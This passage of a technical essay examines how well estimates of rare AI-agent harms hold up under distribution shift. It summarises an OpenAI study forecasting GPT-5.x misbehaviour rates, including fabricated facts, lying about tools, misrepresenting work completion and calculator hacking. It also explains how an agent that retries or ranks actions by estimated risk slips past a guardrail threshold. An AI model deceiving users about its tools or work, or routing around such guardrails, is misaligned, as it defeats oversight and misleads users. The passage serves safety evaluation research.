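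A developer therefore has to choose a distance as well as a limit, and the data may give little guidance on which distance is right. In the examples of Birghila and colleagues, this choice can matter more than the fitted model. Under a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move along the scale of losses, the worst-case tail falls at a rate that depends only on how the analyst measures that movement, not on the fitted model's tail.

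Worst-case bounds can also be modest. Birghila and colleagues fitted a tail to the largest 5% of 2,167 Danish fire insurance claims from 1980 to 1990. They calculated worst cases under a Wasserstein distance and under a Hellinger divergence, a relative of chi-squared. Both worst cases were only slightly above the ordinary 95% confidence limits.

That result offers little reassurance about deployment, because the permitted distances come from comparing the fitted model with the same claims. The bounds therefore allow for a poorly fitting model but not for a later change in the claims. The order of the Hellinger divergence was also chosen to make its tail exponent match one end of the confidence interval, which partly explains why the two agree.

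### What a typical shift does

The bounds describe the worst case. A shift produces the 101-fold rise in the table only if it makes every harmful case about a hundred times as common while leaving the harmless ones almost unchanged. Most changes in an agent's workload are not tied to harm in this way.

Suppose the ten daily harms among the routine actions come equally from ten kinds of action, and the volume of each kind independently rises or falls by about 10% after launch. The chi-squared distance is then about 0.01, as in the table, but the harm rate typically changes by only about 3%, because the increases and decreases partly cancel. If the harms among the reviewed actions also came equally from ten kinds, their rate would change by about 3% too, so the tail would lose no more calibration than the rest, even measured as a ratio.

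The harm rate can also rise much less than the bound allows when the shift is less even. Suppose the new kind of action in the opening example did occur in evaluation, but only once in 100,000 routine actions, and becomes a hundred times as common after launch. The Kullback–Leibler distance is about 0.0036, so the bound allows a 660-fold rise in the harm rate, but the actual rise is again elevenfold.

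A shift can change the probability by 3% or elevenfold, depending on whether it brings in actions much more dangerous than forecast. The type of shift gives some indication of whether it will.

### Label, covariate and conditional shift in log-odds

Label shift multiplies all odds of harm by the same factor. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) proves that this holds for the observed frequencies in bins of forecasts as well as for exact probabilities. In one of the paper's simulations, one of two classes grows from 50% to 80% of cases. The odds of that class quadruple, so a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.8. The same factor would turn one in a million into four in a million. Both probabilities rise by 1.39 in log-odds, so on that scale the shift is no larger in the tail.

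Label shift is also relatively easy to notice, because it affects the forecasts that reviewers can check. If harmful actions became ten times as common in the running example, the harms among the routine actions would rise from ten to about 100 a day. The review queue would grow from 10,000 to about 28,000 actions, and the harmful share would rise from 20% to about 71%. Reviewers would see the difference within the first hundred cases. Label shift can also make forecasts too high, for instance if attackers give up because the guardrail keeps stopping them.

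Under covariate shift, new inputs can only expose errors the estimator already makes, and the possible damage depends on how much the true risks vary among actions with the same forecast. If σ is their standard deviation and δ is the chi-squared distance between the old and new mixes of inputs, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|r-p|\le\sigma\sqrt{\delta}$$

If the true risks of the routine actions average one in a million with a standard deviation of one in a million, a chi-squared distance of 0.01 can raise their harm rate by at most 10%. In the earlier example, 20 of the routine actions have an even chance of causing harm and the rest have practically none. The average is still one in a million, but the standard deviation is about 0.0007, so the same distance can raise the harm rate as much as 72-fold. At that maximum, the agent would propose about 1,430 of the dangerous actions a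 day instead of 20.

By the same reasoning, the rate for the reviewed actions could also rise by at most 10% if their true risks had a standard deviation of 0.2, equal to their average. So under covariate shift, small probabilities have no inherent disadvantage when the estimator separates risks equally well, in relative terms, at every level. Their disadvantage is that the estimator can underestimate them by a much larger factor. An action with a forecast of 0.2 can be at most five times as dangerous as its forecast, while one with a forecast of one in a million can be up to a million times as dangerous.

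Conditional shift has no comparable limit, because the probability of harm for the same input can change to any value. Sometimes the shift changes all the odds by the same factor, as label shift does. It can also add the same small risk to every action, as in the earlier example of a compromised tool, or affect only actions with high forecasts. Suppose most of the reviewed actions are deletions and the company introduces reliable backups. The true risk of those deletions might fall from 0.2 to 0.02 while the risk of the routine actions stays the same.

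| Change after launch | One in a million becomes | Change in log-odds | 0.2 becomes | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift multiplies all odds by ten | 10 in a million | 2.3 | 0.71 | 2.3 |
| Covariate shift raises the dangerous routine actions from 20 to 2,000 | 100 in a million | 4.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Conditional shift adds a risk of 1 in 10,000 to every action | 101 in a million | 4.6 | 0.20008 | 0.0005 |
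| Conditional shift from new backups makes deletions safer | One in a million | 0 | 0.02 | −2.5 |

Tail probabilities therefore lose calibration first when harms occur for reasons unrelated to the forecast, as in the second and third rows, but not in every case.

### When the agent chooses among actions

The shifts discussed so far come from outside, through new users, attackers or tools. An agent can also cause a shift by choosing its actions based on their scores.

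Suppose the agent can do a task in 100 ways, all with the same true probability of harm. The estimator's errors in the natural log of that probability are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical forecast is then too high or too low by a factor of two to three. If the agent picks the action with the lowest forecast, it picks the one whose risk is most underestimated. The lowest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about −2.5, so the chosen forecast is typically too low by a factor of e^2.5, or about 12.

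The table shows how this factor depends on the number of options and the size of the errors.

| Equally risky options | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 22 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 12 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 26 | 650 |

The size of the underestimate depends less on the number of options than on the quality of the estimator. When the standard deviation is 1, going from 100 options to 1,000 roughly doubles the underestimate, while doubling the standard deviation makes it about 12 times as large.

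This can happen even if the estimator is well calibrated on the evaluation data. Actions in an evaluation set may differ in risk by many orders of magnitude, so a low forecast there usually indicates a safe action. Among 100 equally risky versions of one action, the differences between forecasts come entirely from estimation error. If the 100 options instead varied in risk independently and as much as the evaluation actions do, the one with the lowest calibrated forecast would on average be as safe as forecast.

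A threshold also becomes weaker when an agent can choose among several versions of an action. The earlier $3 action has a threshold of three in a million. If its true probability is one in 100,000 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the forecast falls below the threshold about 11% of the time, so the guardrail blocks about 89% of such actions when the agent makes one attempt at each. If the agent can try ten versions with independent errors, at least one gets through about 70% of the time, and with 100 versions at least one almost always does.

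An agent can have this effect without trying to evade the guardrail. An agent that rewrites a blocked command until it runs will have it, and so will a planner that ranks options by estimated risk and picks the option with the lowest estimate.

The twelvefold underestimate assumes independent errors, but similar actions tend to share errors. If half the variance came from an error common to all 100 versions, selection would cause an underestimate of about sixfold. The shared error could also make the forecast too high or too low.

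If forecast errors are equally large in log-odds, selection distorts small and large forecasts by the same amount on that scale. With 100 options that each had a true probability of 0.2 and log-odds errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest forecast would typically be about 0.02, which is again a change of 2.5 in log-odds. In practice, the tail is more exposed because forecasts there depend on an extrapolated map, which probably makes their errors larger, and because actions with low forecasts run without review.

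### Measurements of recalibration under shift

Researchers have measured how shift affects recalibrated forecasts, but mostly for probabilities far above one in ten thousand. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) is an early and influential study, though it predates current language models and is now mainly of historical interest. *Field-aware Calibration* (Pan, Ao and colleagues, 2020) cites it to show that recalibration works only if the labelled data resemble the data that follow, and can otherwise make forecasts worse.

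Pampari and Ermon observed this failure in the synthetic example described earlier. On the shifted data, their isotonic map could move the raw forecasts further from the true frequencies.

In *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on data with many more examples of some classes than of others, then tested them on balanced data. Under this label shift, accuracy fell and average calibration error rose. They measured the error in 15 bins with equal numbers of cases and averaged it over classes, so the results don't show whether calibration worsened most for the smallest probabilities.

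Pan and colleagues provide the most relevant measurements because they used relative error. They predicted clicks on online advertisements in three data sets, loan defaults in a fourth and insurance claims in a fifth. They split each data set by date or by position in the file, so that the test cases came later than the cases used to fit the recalibration map. They grouped the test cases by a feature such as the website or the borrower's state. For each group, they divided the gap between predicted and actual events by the number of actual events, then averaged the results, giving larger groups more weight.

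The failure occurred on Avazu, a set of 40.4 million advertisement records covering ten days. Pan and colleagues trained a neural network on six days, fitted the calibration maps on the next two and tested on the last two. The average relative error across websites was 12.9% for the raw forecasts, 15.2% after Platt scaling and 18.6% after isotonic regression.

The relative error across websites rose by more than 40% after isotonic regression, but the usual scores barely changed. Log loss improved slightly, from 0.3920 for the raw forecasts to 0.3917, and the Brier score changed by only 0.0001.

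Recalibration reduced the relative error on the other four data sets, as the table shows.

| Data set | Raw forecasts | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avazu, clicks | 12.9% | 15.2% | 18.6% |
| Criteo, clicks | 7.5% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Tencent, clicks | 27.1% | 25.7% | 25.5% |
| Lending Club, loan defaults | 49.2% | 23.9% | 13.8% |
| Porto Seguro, insurance claims | 28.6% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

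Recalibration maps fitted on earlier data usually helped. A developer who skipped recalibration because of the Avazu result would have done much worse on the loans and insurance claims.

Pan and colleagues attribute the Avazu result to shift between the days. But they didn't run the same test on unshifted data, and a single map can increase errors on individual websites even without a shift. If the model overestimates clicks on some sites and underestimates them on others at the same score, any adjustment that helps one group hurts the other. When they swapped the data, training the model on the two later days and fitting a more flexible map on the six earlier ones, recalibration again increased the error, from 15.6% to 16.4%.

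Pan and colleagues also trained a recalibration model that received all the original inputs along with the raw score, which lowered the relative error on Avazu to 10.9%. Continuing to train the original network on the two days of data reserved for recalibration did almost as well, at 11.2%. Both methods need enough events to learn from. Two days of advertising provide a great many clicks, but two days of routine agent actions in the running example would contain about 20 harms.

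## Predicted and observed misbehaviour rates in OpenAI's model releases

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published by OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often new models in the GPT-5 series would misbehave in ChatGPT, then checked the forecasts against real traffic after each release. Some of the rates were below one in ten thousand, much lower than those of clicks, loan defaults and insurance claims, which are common enough to count easily.

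### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The researchers take conversations that users had with the previous model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Automated graders, which are fixed prompts to GPT-5 Thinking, then check the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are types of disallowed content, such as harassment. Most of the others are forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that category. After release, the same graders label a sample of the new model's real replies.

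The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The sample excludes enterprise, API and coding-agent traffic, as well as conversations with file attachments.

One category is calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this in 35 of every 100,000 replies. Like Anthropic's figure for irreversible tool calls, this is a rate over all traffic, not a probability for any single reply, so the study tests a weaker property than the calibration of a harm estimator.

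### How good the forecasts were

Forecast and observed misbehaviour rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 20 categories and three releases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the largest errors roughly ten times that. Williams and colleagues describe the forecasts as generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. For GPT-5.4, 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two and 19 were within a factor of five.

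The simulation's correlation, calculated from the published GPT-5.4 rates, is 0.88, only slightly more than the 0.87 for a forecaster who repeats GPT-5.2's rates. Both are high because GPT-5.4's rates range from about 2 to 322 per 100,000, so anyone who knows roughly which behaviours are common will get a high correlation.

Williams and colleagues registered a test of the simulation against that simple forecaster before they looked at the GPT-5.4 outcomes. They scored both by log loss, averaged over the 20 categories. The simulation did better in 11 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher, and the test did not support the hypothesis that it was more accurate (p = 0.657).

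The simulation had a smaller relative error than the previous model's rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Its best result was for lying about tools, where GPT-5.2's rate was 65 per 100,000, the simulation forecast 198 for GPT-5.4, and the observed rate was 207. But splitting the categories this way favours the simulation, because the previous rate is bound to be a poor forecast wherever the rate changed a lot. Nobody knows beforehand which categories those will be.

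Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They improved the simulation after the release and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team inspected the outcomes. The team therefore produced the final forecasts without seeing the results, but not entirely before deployment. After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected two errors in the figures for the competing forecasts, and both corrections made the simulation look worse by comparison.

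### A fitted line that went wrong

The other competing method used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real user messages that had previously led models to misbehave. These prompts cover nine of the disallowed-content categories. For each category, Williams and colleagues used data from the three earlier models to fit a straight line relating the logarithm of the failure rate on the prompts to the logarithm of the rate in production. They then used the line to forecast the production rate for GPT-5.4.

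This recalibration map has only three data points and, as is common with such maps, it failed where the data didn't constrain it. For non-violent wrongdoing, the earlier models had failed on between 7.7% and 16.3% of the prompts. GPT-5.4 failed on none, which is below the range used to fit the line. The line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 11.4, sixteen times as high and close to GPT-5.2's 13.2. For extremism, all three earlier models had failed on none of the prompts, so there was no variation to fit the line to. It predicted 0.1 per 100,000, and the observed rate was 4.6.

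The simulation had the lower log loss in six of the nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this result as confirmatory, because they corrected the competing estimates after seeing the outcomes. Over the three releases, the rate in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 on 13 occasions. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of these changes and the prompts for seven. Three of the prompts' six misses were for extremism, where their failure rate was zero every time.

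### Do common categories dominate the average?

The table lists all 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, from the most common behaviour to the rarest. Rates and gaps are per 100,000 replies. The ratio is the relative error. The last column shows how much each error adds to the mean log loss over the 20 categories, in millionths, compared with a forecast equal to the observed rate. Williams and colleagues publish the rates, and the last three columns are calculated from them.

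| Category | Observed | Forecast | Ratio | Gap | Added to mean log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 2.5 | 195.1 | 52.4 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 259.1 | 281.2 | 1.1 | 22.1 | 0.4 |
| Conceals uncertainty | 246.8 | 339.0 | 1.4 | 92.2 | 7.0 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 1.0 | 8.6 | 0.1 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 1.2 | 18.1 | 0.8 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 1.7 | 26.9 | 4.1 |
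| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 1.6 | 13.9 | 1.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 21 | 33.5 | 36.6 |
| Claims real-world experiences | 34.5 | 15.4 | 2.2 | 19.1 | 4.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 32.1 | 10.6 | 3.0 | 21.5 | 7.0 |
| Confirmation hacking | 17.6 | 22.6 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
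| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Claims background work | 8.3 | 12.1 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| Mental health | 5.2 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Evaluation awareness | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The four most common categories account for 67% of the total absolute gap and the ten rarest for 5%. The same weighting by frequency limits how much a rare group can add to ECE. The forecasts imply a total of 1,222 flags per 100,000 replies, and the graders raised 1,444. A developer who compared only these totals would see an 18% error and miss the 21-fold error in calculator hacking.

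The four most common categories account for 51% of the added log loss. Calculator hacking makes up only 2.4% of the flags but accounts for 31% of the added loss, so a large enough error in a moderately rare category can noticeably raise average log loss. The ten rarest categories still contribute less than 3% in total. When forecasts are wrong by the same ratio, the added loss is proportional to the category's rate. If the forecast for extremism had been ten times too low, it would have added about 3.2 millionths, which is less than harassment adds with a forecast that was only 1.7 times too low.

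One of the corrections shows how much a single common category can affect the average. The registered analysis listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. With the wrong figure, the simulation had a lower average log loss than the previous-rate forecast, but correcting it reversed the order. That entry accounts for almost all of the change, and no plausible correction to the extremism or self-harm figures could have had the same effect.

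### Does relative error grow as the rate falls?

In these data, predictions are mostly no less accurate for rare categories of misbehaviour than for common ones. The median ratio between predicted and observed rates is 1.4 for the ten categories with the lowest observed rates and 1.6 for the ten with the highest. The largest error is for calculator hacking, the eighth most common category.

Over all three releases, the median ratio is about 1.6 both for the eight forecasts where the observed rate was below 10 per 100,000 and for the 19 where it was higher. In the latest release, extremism appears to support the claim, since it had the lowest forecast of all and the largest ratio among the nine categories that the Challenging Prompts cover. But self-harm, which had an even lower observed rate, was off by a factor of only 1.5, and the other seven categories show no clear trend. The pattern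 does not recur in the earlier releases, where the largest ratio among the nine was for sexual content involving minors with GPT-5.1 and for violent wrongdoing with GPT-5.2.

Sorting by the forecast, which is all a developer has before release, changes the answer a little. The ten lowest forecasts have a median ratio of 1.5 and the ten highest have a median of 1.3, and the three largest ratios are all among the ten lowest forecasts. The sorting itself causes part of this pattern, since a forecast that is much too low tends to fall near the bottom of the list. Sorting by GPT-5.2's rates avoids that problem and happens to put the same ten categories in the lower half. With only 20 categories, the difference between 1.5 and 1.3 is weak evidence.

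Small counts make the forecasts for rare categories harder to interpret. If the extremism forecast came from about 200,000 replays, it is based on about two flagged replies. (Williams and colleagues add half a case to every count so that no forecast is zero.) If extremism were as common in the simulation as in production, a shortfall this large would occur about 1% of the time. Among 20 categories, the chance of at least one such shortfall could be as high as 20%. The forecast for extremism was 1.3 per 100,000 for all three releases, while the observed rates were 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6. Chance can't explain the low forecast for calculator hacking, which corresponds to about three cases in 200,000 replays when there should have been about 70.

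Grader errors could also hide a trend. Suppose the graders wrongly flag 2 replies per 100,000 in some category, both in the simulation and in production. If the true rate per 100,000 were 1 in production and 0.1 in the simulation, the measured rates would be 3.0 and 2.1, and a tenfold error would look like a 1.4-fold error. False flags pull the ratio closer to 1 when the behaviour is rarer.

The direction of the errors is more consistent than their size. The nine GPT-5.4 forecasts with the largest error ratios were all too low, so a developer who treated the forecasts as cautious estimates would have been wrong in those cases.

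### Where the largest errors came from

A forecast can fail because users send the new model different messages, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions under which the model runs in ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues separated these causes after release by replaying the new GPT-5.4 conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. The total error is then a product of two factors:

$$\frac{\text{observed rate}}{\text{forecast}}=\frac{\text{observed rate}}{\text{replay of new conversations}}\times\frac{\text{replay of new conversations}}{\text{replay of old conversations}}$$

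The first factor measures the effect of the simulated environment, since the model and conversations are the same. The second measures the effect of changing the conversations, with the same model and environment. The two effects can partly cancel if one factor is above 1 and the other is below 1.

The largest errors came mainly from imperfect simulation of the environment. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The prediction for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment accounts for a factor of at least eight. They suspect the main cause was that they generated the replays with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. Calculator hacking also depends on a browser tool, and tools are hard to reproduce because their results depend on websites and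 files that keep changing.

This weakens the claim that covariate shift makes estimates of tail probabilities fail, but supports the claim that conditional shift can. The mix of conversations changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and this covariate shift caused only moderate errors, even at rates as low as a few per 100,000. The 21-fold error arose because the model behaved differently after the same conversation, which is a conditional shift if the input is the conversation alone. A flaw in the test caused that difference, and changes in users or attackers played no part.

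Still, when measured as a ratio, this kind of error is largest for small probabilities. The simulation implied a calculator hacking rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, which was too low by about 33. Its rate for replies that conceal uncertainty was off by 92 per 100,000, but that was only a factor of 1.4 because the behaviour is common. The forecast also got the direction wrong for calculator hacking, which tripled from 11 per 100,000 instead of falling.

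Conversations also change while a model is in use. For the earlier models, Williams and colleagues found that the rate in a typical category varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next, although the opposite was true for the categories that changed most. OpenAI also changed its system prompts during these periods, so users weren't the only cause of the variation. The study drew old conversations from a window of several weeks, and Williams and colleagues now think using only the most recent ones would have been better.

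### Older and public conversations

Williams and colleagues ran a harder test of changing inputs using WildChat, a public collection of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users chatted for free and agreed to publication. They replayed the last turn of 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations.

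Using conversations that were two or three years old and came from a different group of users made the average forecast about 40% worse. This increase in error is statistically significant (p = 0.00014) but small compared with the worst environment error. Forecasts from WildChat were also right about which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Outside researchers don't normally see a model's private reasoning, which the graders use to detect deception. Without it, the average error in the deception and related categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, which could be chance (p = 0.115).

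These averages of ratios also hide large errors. The published figures are probably geometric means, because the 20 ratios for GPT-5.4 have a geometric mean of 1.75 and an ordinary mean of 2.6. A geometric mean gives one 21-fold error about as much weight as four twofold errors.

### Simulating tools for a coding agent

An agent's replies depend on tools far more than a chatbot's do, so the environment problem should be worse for agents. A replayed agent must not act on live systems, because it might cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent.

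The researchers measured realism by showing another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asking it to pick the real one. The judging model chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator. It did so 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from the time of the session, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. Misbehaviour rates for GPT-5.4 in this simulation were close to those in real use. The study also forecasts rates for GPT-5.5 but has no later outcomes to compare them with.

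A simulator could pass that test and still estimate a tail probability badly, because it could fool the judge in nearly every session without ever producing the rare tool response that leads to a harmful action. OpenAI used the same approach for GPT-5.5, and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that 0.01% of the replayed turns showed misbehaviour at the second-highest severity level and none at the highest. It describes the related pipeline for ChatGPT conversations as experimental and warns of "significant biases" in some of its estimates.

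OpenAI used the method again in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. It reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison can be sound even if both rates are wrong, as long as the simulation distorts them by the same factor. But 54,000 tasks are far too few to reveal a one-in-a-million failure.

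### The rarest behaviour the method can find

Williams and colleagues also looked for kinds of misbehaviour that were not on their list. They worked out how common a new kind would have to be for their search of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations to find it reliably. They assumed that the search would always notice a behaviour that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. To keep the total chance of missing any of them below 5%, each one could have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times:

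$$P\left[\mathrm{Binomial}(700{,}000,\theta)<10\right]\le\frac{0.05}{10}$$

The smallest rate θ that meets this condition is about 2.9 in 100,000. At that rate, the sample would contain 20 cases on average. The search found no new kind of misbehaviour. Under the same rule, a simulation with 200,000 replays would reliably find only behaviours that occur at least once in 10,000 replies.

The assumption that ten appearances are always enough is optimistic. It is based on evidence that the search would have found calculator hacking, a fairly common behaviour, before GPT-5.1's release. A related test in the GPT-5.5 system card gives some reason to doubt it. OpenAI removed the descriptions of known kinds of misbehaviour from its Codex monitor's instructions, one at a time, and checked whether the monitor still caught each kind. The monitor rated 95% of the serious cases as at least moderate, but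 it rated fewer than half of them as serious, and human reviewers mainly read the cases rated serious.

A few cases are enough for a rough estimate of how often a behaviour already on the list occurs, so the limit is lower. OpenAI puts this limit at about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 200,000 replays would contain one case on average, with a 37% chance of containing none.

A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is well outside this range. Even a simulation of a million conversations would have about a 90% chance of containing no such failure. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the biased sample. They note that this wouldn't help with failures that depend on a new capability or tool, because the old conversations may contain nothing that would trigger them.

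## Estimating a rare harm rate when ordinary sampling cannot reach it

A test that finds no failures still limits how common they can be. If each of n independent actions causes harm with probability p, the probability that none of them does is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the harm rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

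To get this bound down to one in a million, developers need 3 million actions without a single harm.

### What a count of harms can show

In the running example, 3 million actions are less than a third of a day's routine traffic, but somebody has to check that each one was harmless. If the check detects only half of all harms, the developers need 6 million clean actions for the same bound. The test is also hard to pass. An agent with a true harm rate of one in a million has only a 5% chance of causing no harm in 3 million actions, and even at one in 10 million the chance is only 74%. A company that can tolerate one unreviewed harm a year would have to run the agent for three years without harm to show that it meets this limit.

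Measuring a rate takes more data than bounding it. The relative standard error of an observed harm rate is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of harms, so an error of 10% requires about 100 harms. At a rate of one in a million, that means 100 million routine actions, or ten days of traffic. Parulekar and Liu took their reference probabilities from about 4.3 billion runs of small language models. Even that many runs produce only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion event, which gives a relative standard error of 48%.

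These are sampling errors, meaning differences between the observed rate and the true rate in the distribution that the actions came from. More data from that distribution reduces them but does not reduce the error caused by a shift. Suppose the developers find 100 harms in 100 million routine actions, and then the new kind of action described earlier raises the harm rate to eleven in a million. Their 95% confidence interval, from about 0.8 to 1.2 in a million, is now far too low. A hundred times as much data from before the shift would narrow the interval to between 0.98 and 1.02 in a million, still far below the rate in deployment.

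### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed by drawing them from an altered system in which harm is more common, then correcting for the alteration. The estimated harm rate is

$$\hat r=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here x_i is one of k sampled outputs, p(x) is the probability that the real system produces output x, and q(x) is the probability that the altered system produces it. The value of h(x) is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 otherwise. An output that the altered system produces more often than the real system does gets a weight p/q below 1.

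Suppose an agent asked to free up disk space deletes a backup folder once in 100,000 runs, and one in ten of these deletions destroys the only copy of some data, so the harm rate is one in a million. Testers alter the agent so that it deletes the folder in half of all runs but otherwise behaves as before. Each deletion then has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. In 1,000 runs, the agent deletes the folder about 500 times, and about 50 of these deletions destroy data. The weights of those 50 deletions add up to 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of one in a million, with a relative standard error of about 14%. Ordinary sampling would need about 53 million runs to be as precise.

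The estimate is unbiased as long as the altered system can produce every harmful output that the real one can. But this only makes it right on average over many tests, and most individual tests may be far off. Suppose the agent also destroys the data with a different command in ten out of every million runs, making the true harm rate eleven in a million. The testers did not think of this command, and the altered agent uses it half as often as the real one because half of its runs now end in a deletion. In 99.5% of tests with 1,000 runs, the command never appears, and the estimate stays near one in a million. In the other 0.5%, it appears with a weight of 2, and the estimate jumps to about 2,000 in a million. A team that repeated the test ten times would probably get ten similar answers, all about 11 times too low.

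Developers can also use importance sampling to choose which actions to label. After the harm rate shifts to eleven in a million, they would have to label about 900,000 random routine actions to find ten harms. If they suspected the new kind of action and labelled 1,000 of those, they would also find about ten. They could then multiply the observed 1% by the new actions' share of the traffic, one in 1,000, to estimate that these actions add ten in a million to the overall rate. They would learn nothing new about harms among the other actions.

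### Harmful replies to a fixed prompt

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to harmful replies from five small open-weight language models. They first sent each model 313 harmful requests, 10,000 times each, and had an automated judge label the replies. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next word, it replied harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled words according to their probabilities, as chatbots normally do, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%.

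To estimate the probability of a harmful reply to each request, they changed the model's internal activations to make such replies more common, sampled from the altered model and reweighted the results. They also searched for the best strength of alteration, because a heavily altered model gives replies that the original would almost never give, which makes the weights erratic. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. With 1,000 samples, the estimates for most requests agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in reply to harmless but leading questions, and it saved the most samples where the behaviour was rarest.

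The evidence of agreement is weakest for the smallest probabilities. If the true probability of a harmful reply is one in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 ordinary samples contain none. Because Angell and colleagues left requests with no harmful reply out of the comparison, the ordinary estimate for the remaining requests at this level would average about 1.6 in 10,000, which is too high. Ordinary sampling provides almost no check on much smaller probabilities. Both methods also rely on the same judge, so comparing them can't reveal the judge's mistakes.

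Each estimate describes how one model replies to one exact prompt. It remains correct under covariate shift, so developers could weight the estimates by how often each prompt occurs in deployment to get a new average. They can't do this for prompts they never tested, and they need new estimates if the model, its instructions or its tools change.

### How much rewording changes the probability

An estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the harm rate of another prompt with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues had another language model, Grok-3, paraphrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harm. The paraphrases changed the probability of a harmful reply by up to several orders of magnitude. The table shows the results for a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes.

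| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.9 in a million | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1 in a million | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 200 in a million | 0.45 |

The rewordings in the table are the worst of 25, so they show how widely the probability can vary but don't show the effect of a typical rewording. The two smallest probabilities are far too low for 10,000 ordinary samples to confirm. A separate check with ordinary sampling supports the general result. For each of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues sampled 100 replies to the original and 100 to its most harmful rewording. The share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, from 11% to 61% for Llama and from 17% to 64% for Qwen.

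A small change in how people phrase a request can therefore matter more than any sampling error. Suppose one in 1,000 people who send Phi-4 the request in the table use the worst wording and everyone else uses the original. The average probability of a harmful reply is then about 190 in a million, roughly 200 times the estimate for the original wording. Sampling more replies to the original wording would never detect this increase.

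Angell and colleagues also put a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings in an evaluation set and treated the rest as deployment. They used the estimates for the evaluation set to predict how likely it was that at least one of n deployment prompts would exceed a given probability of harm. The predictions were accurate, but a random split gives both sets the same distribution, and rewordings of the same request usually appear in both. The result therefore shows that the method can handle sampling error, but not how it would perform after a shift.

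### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

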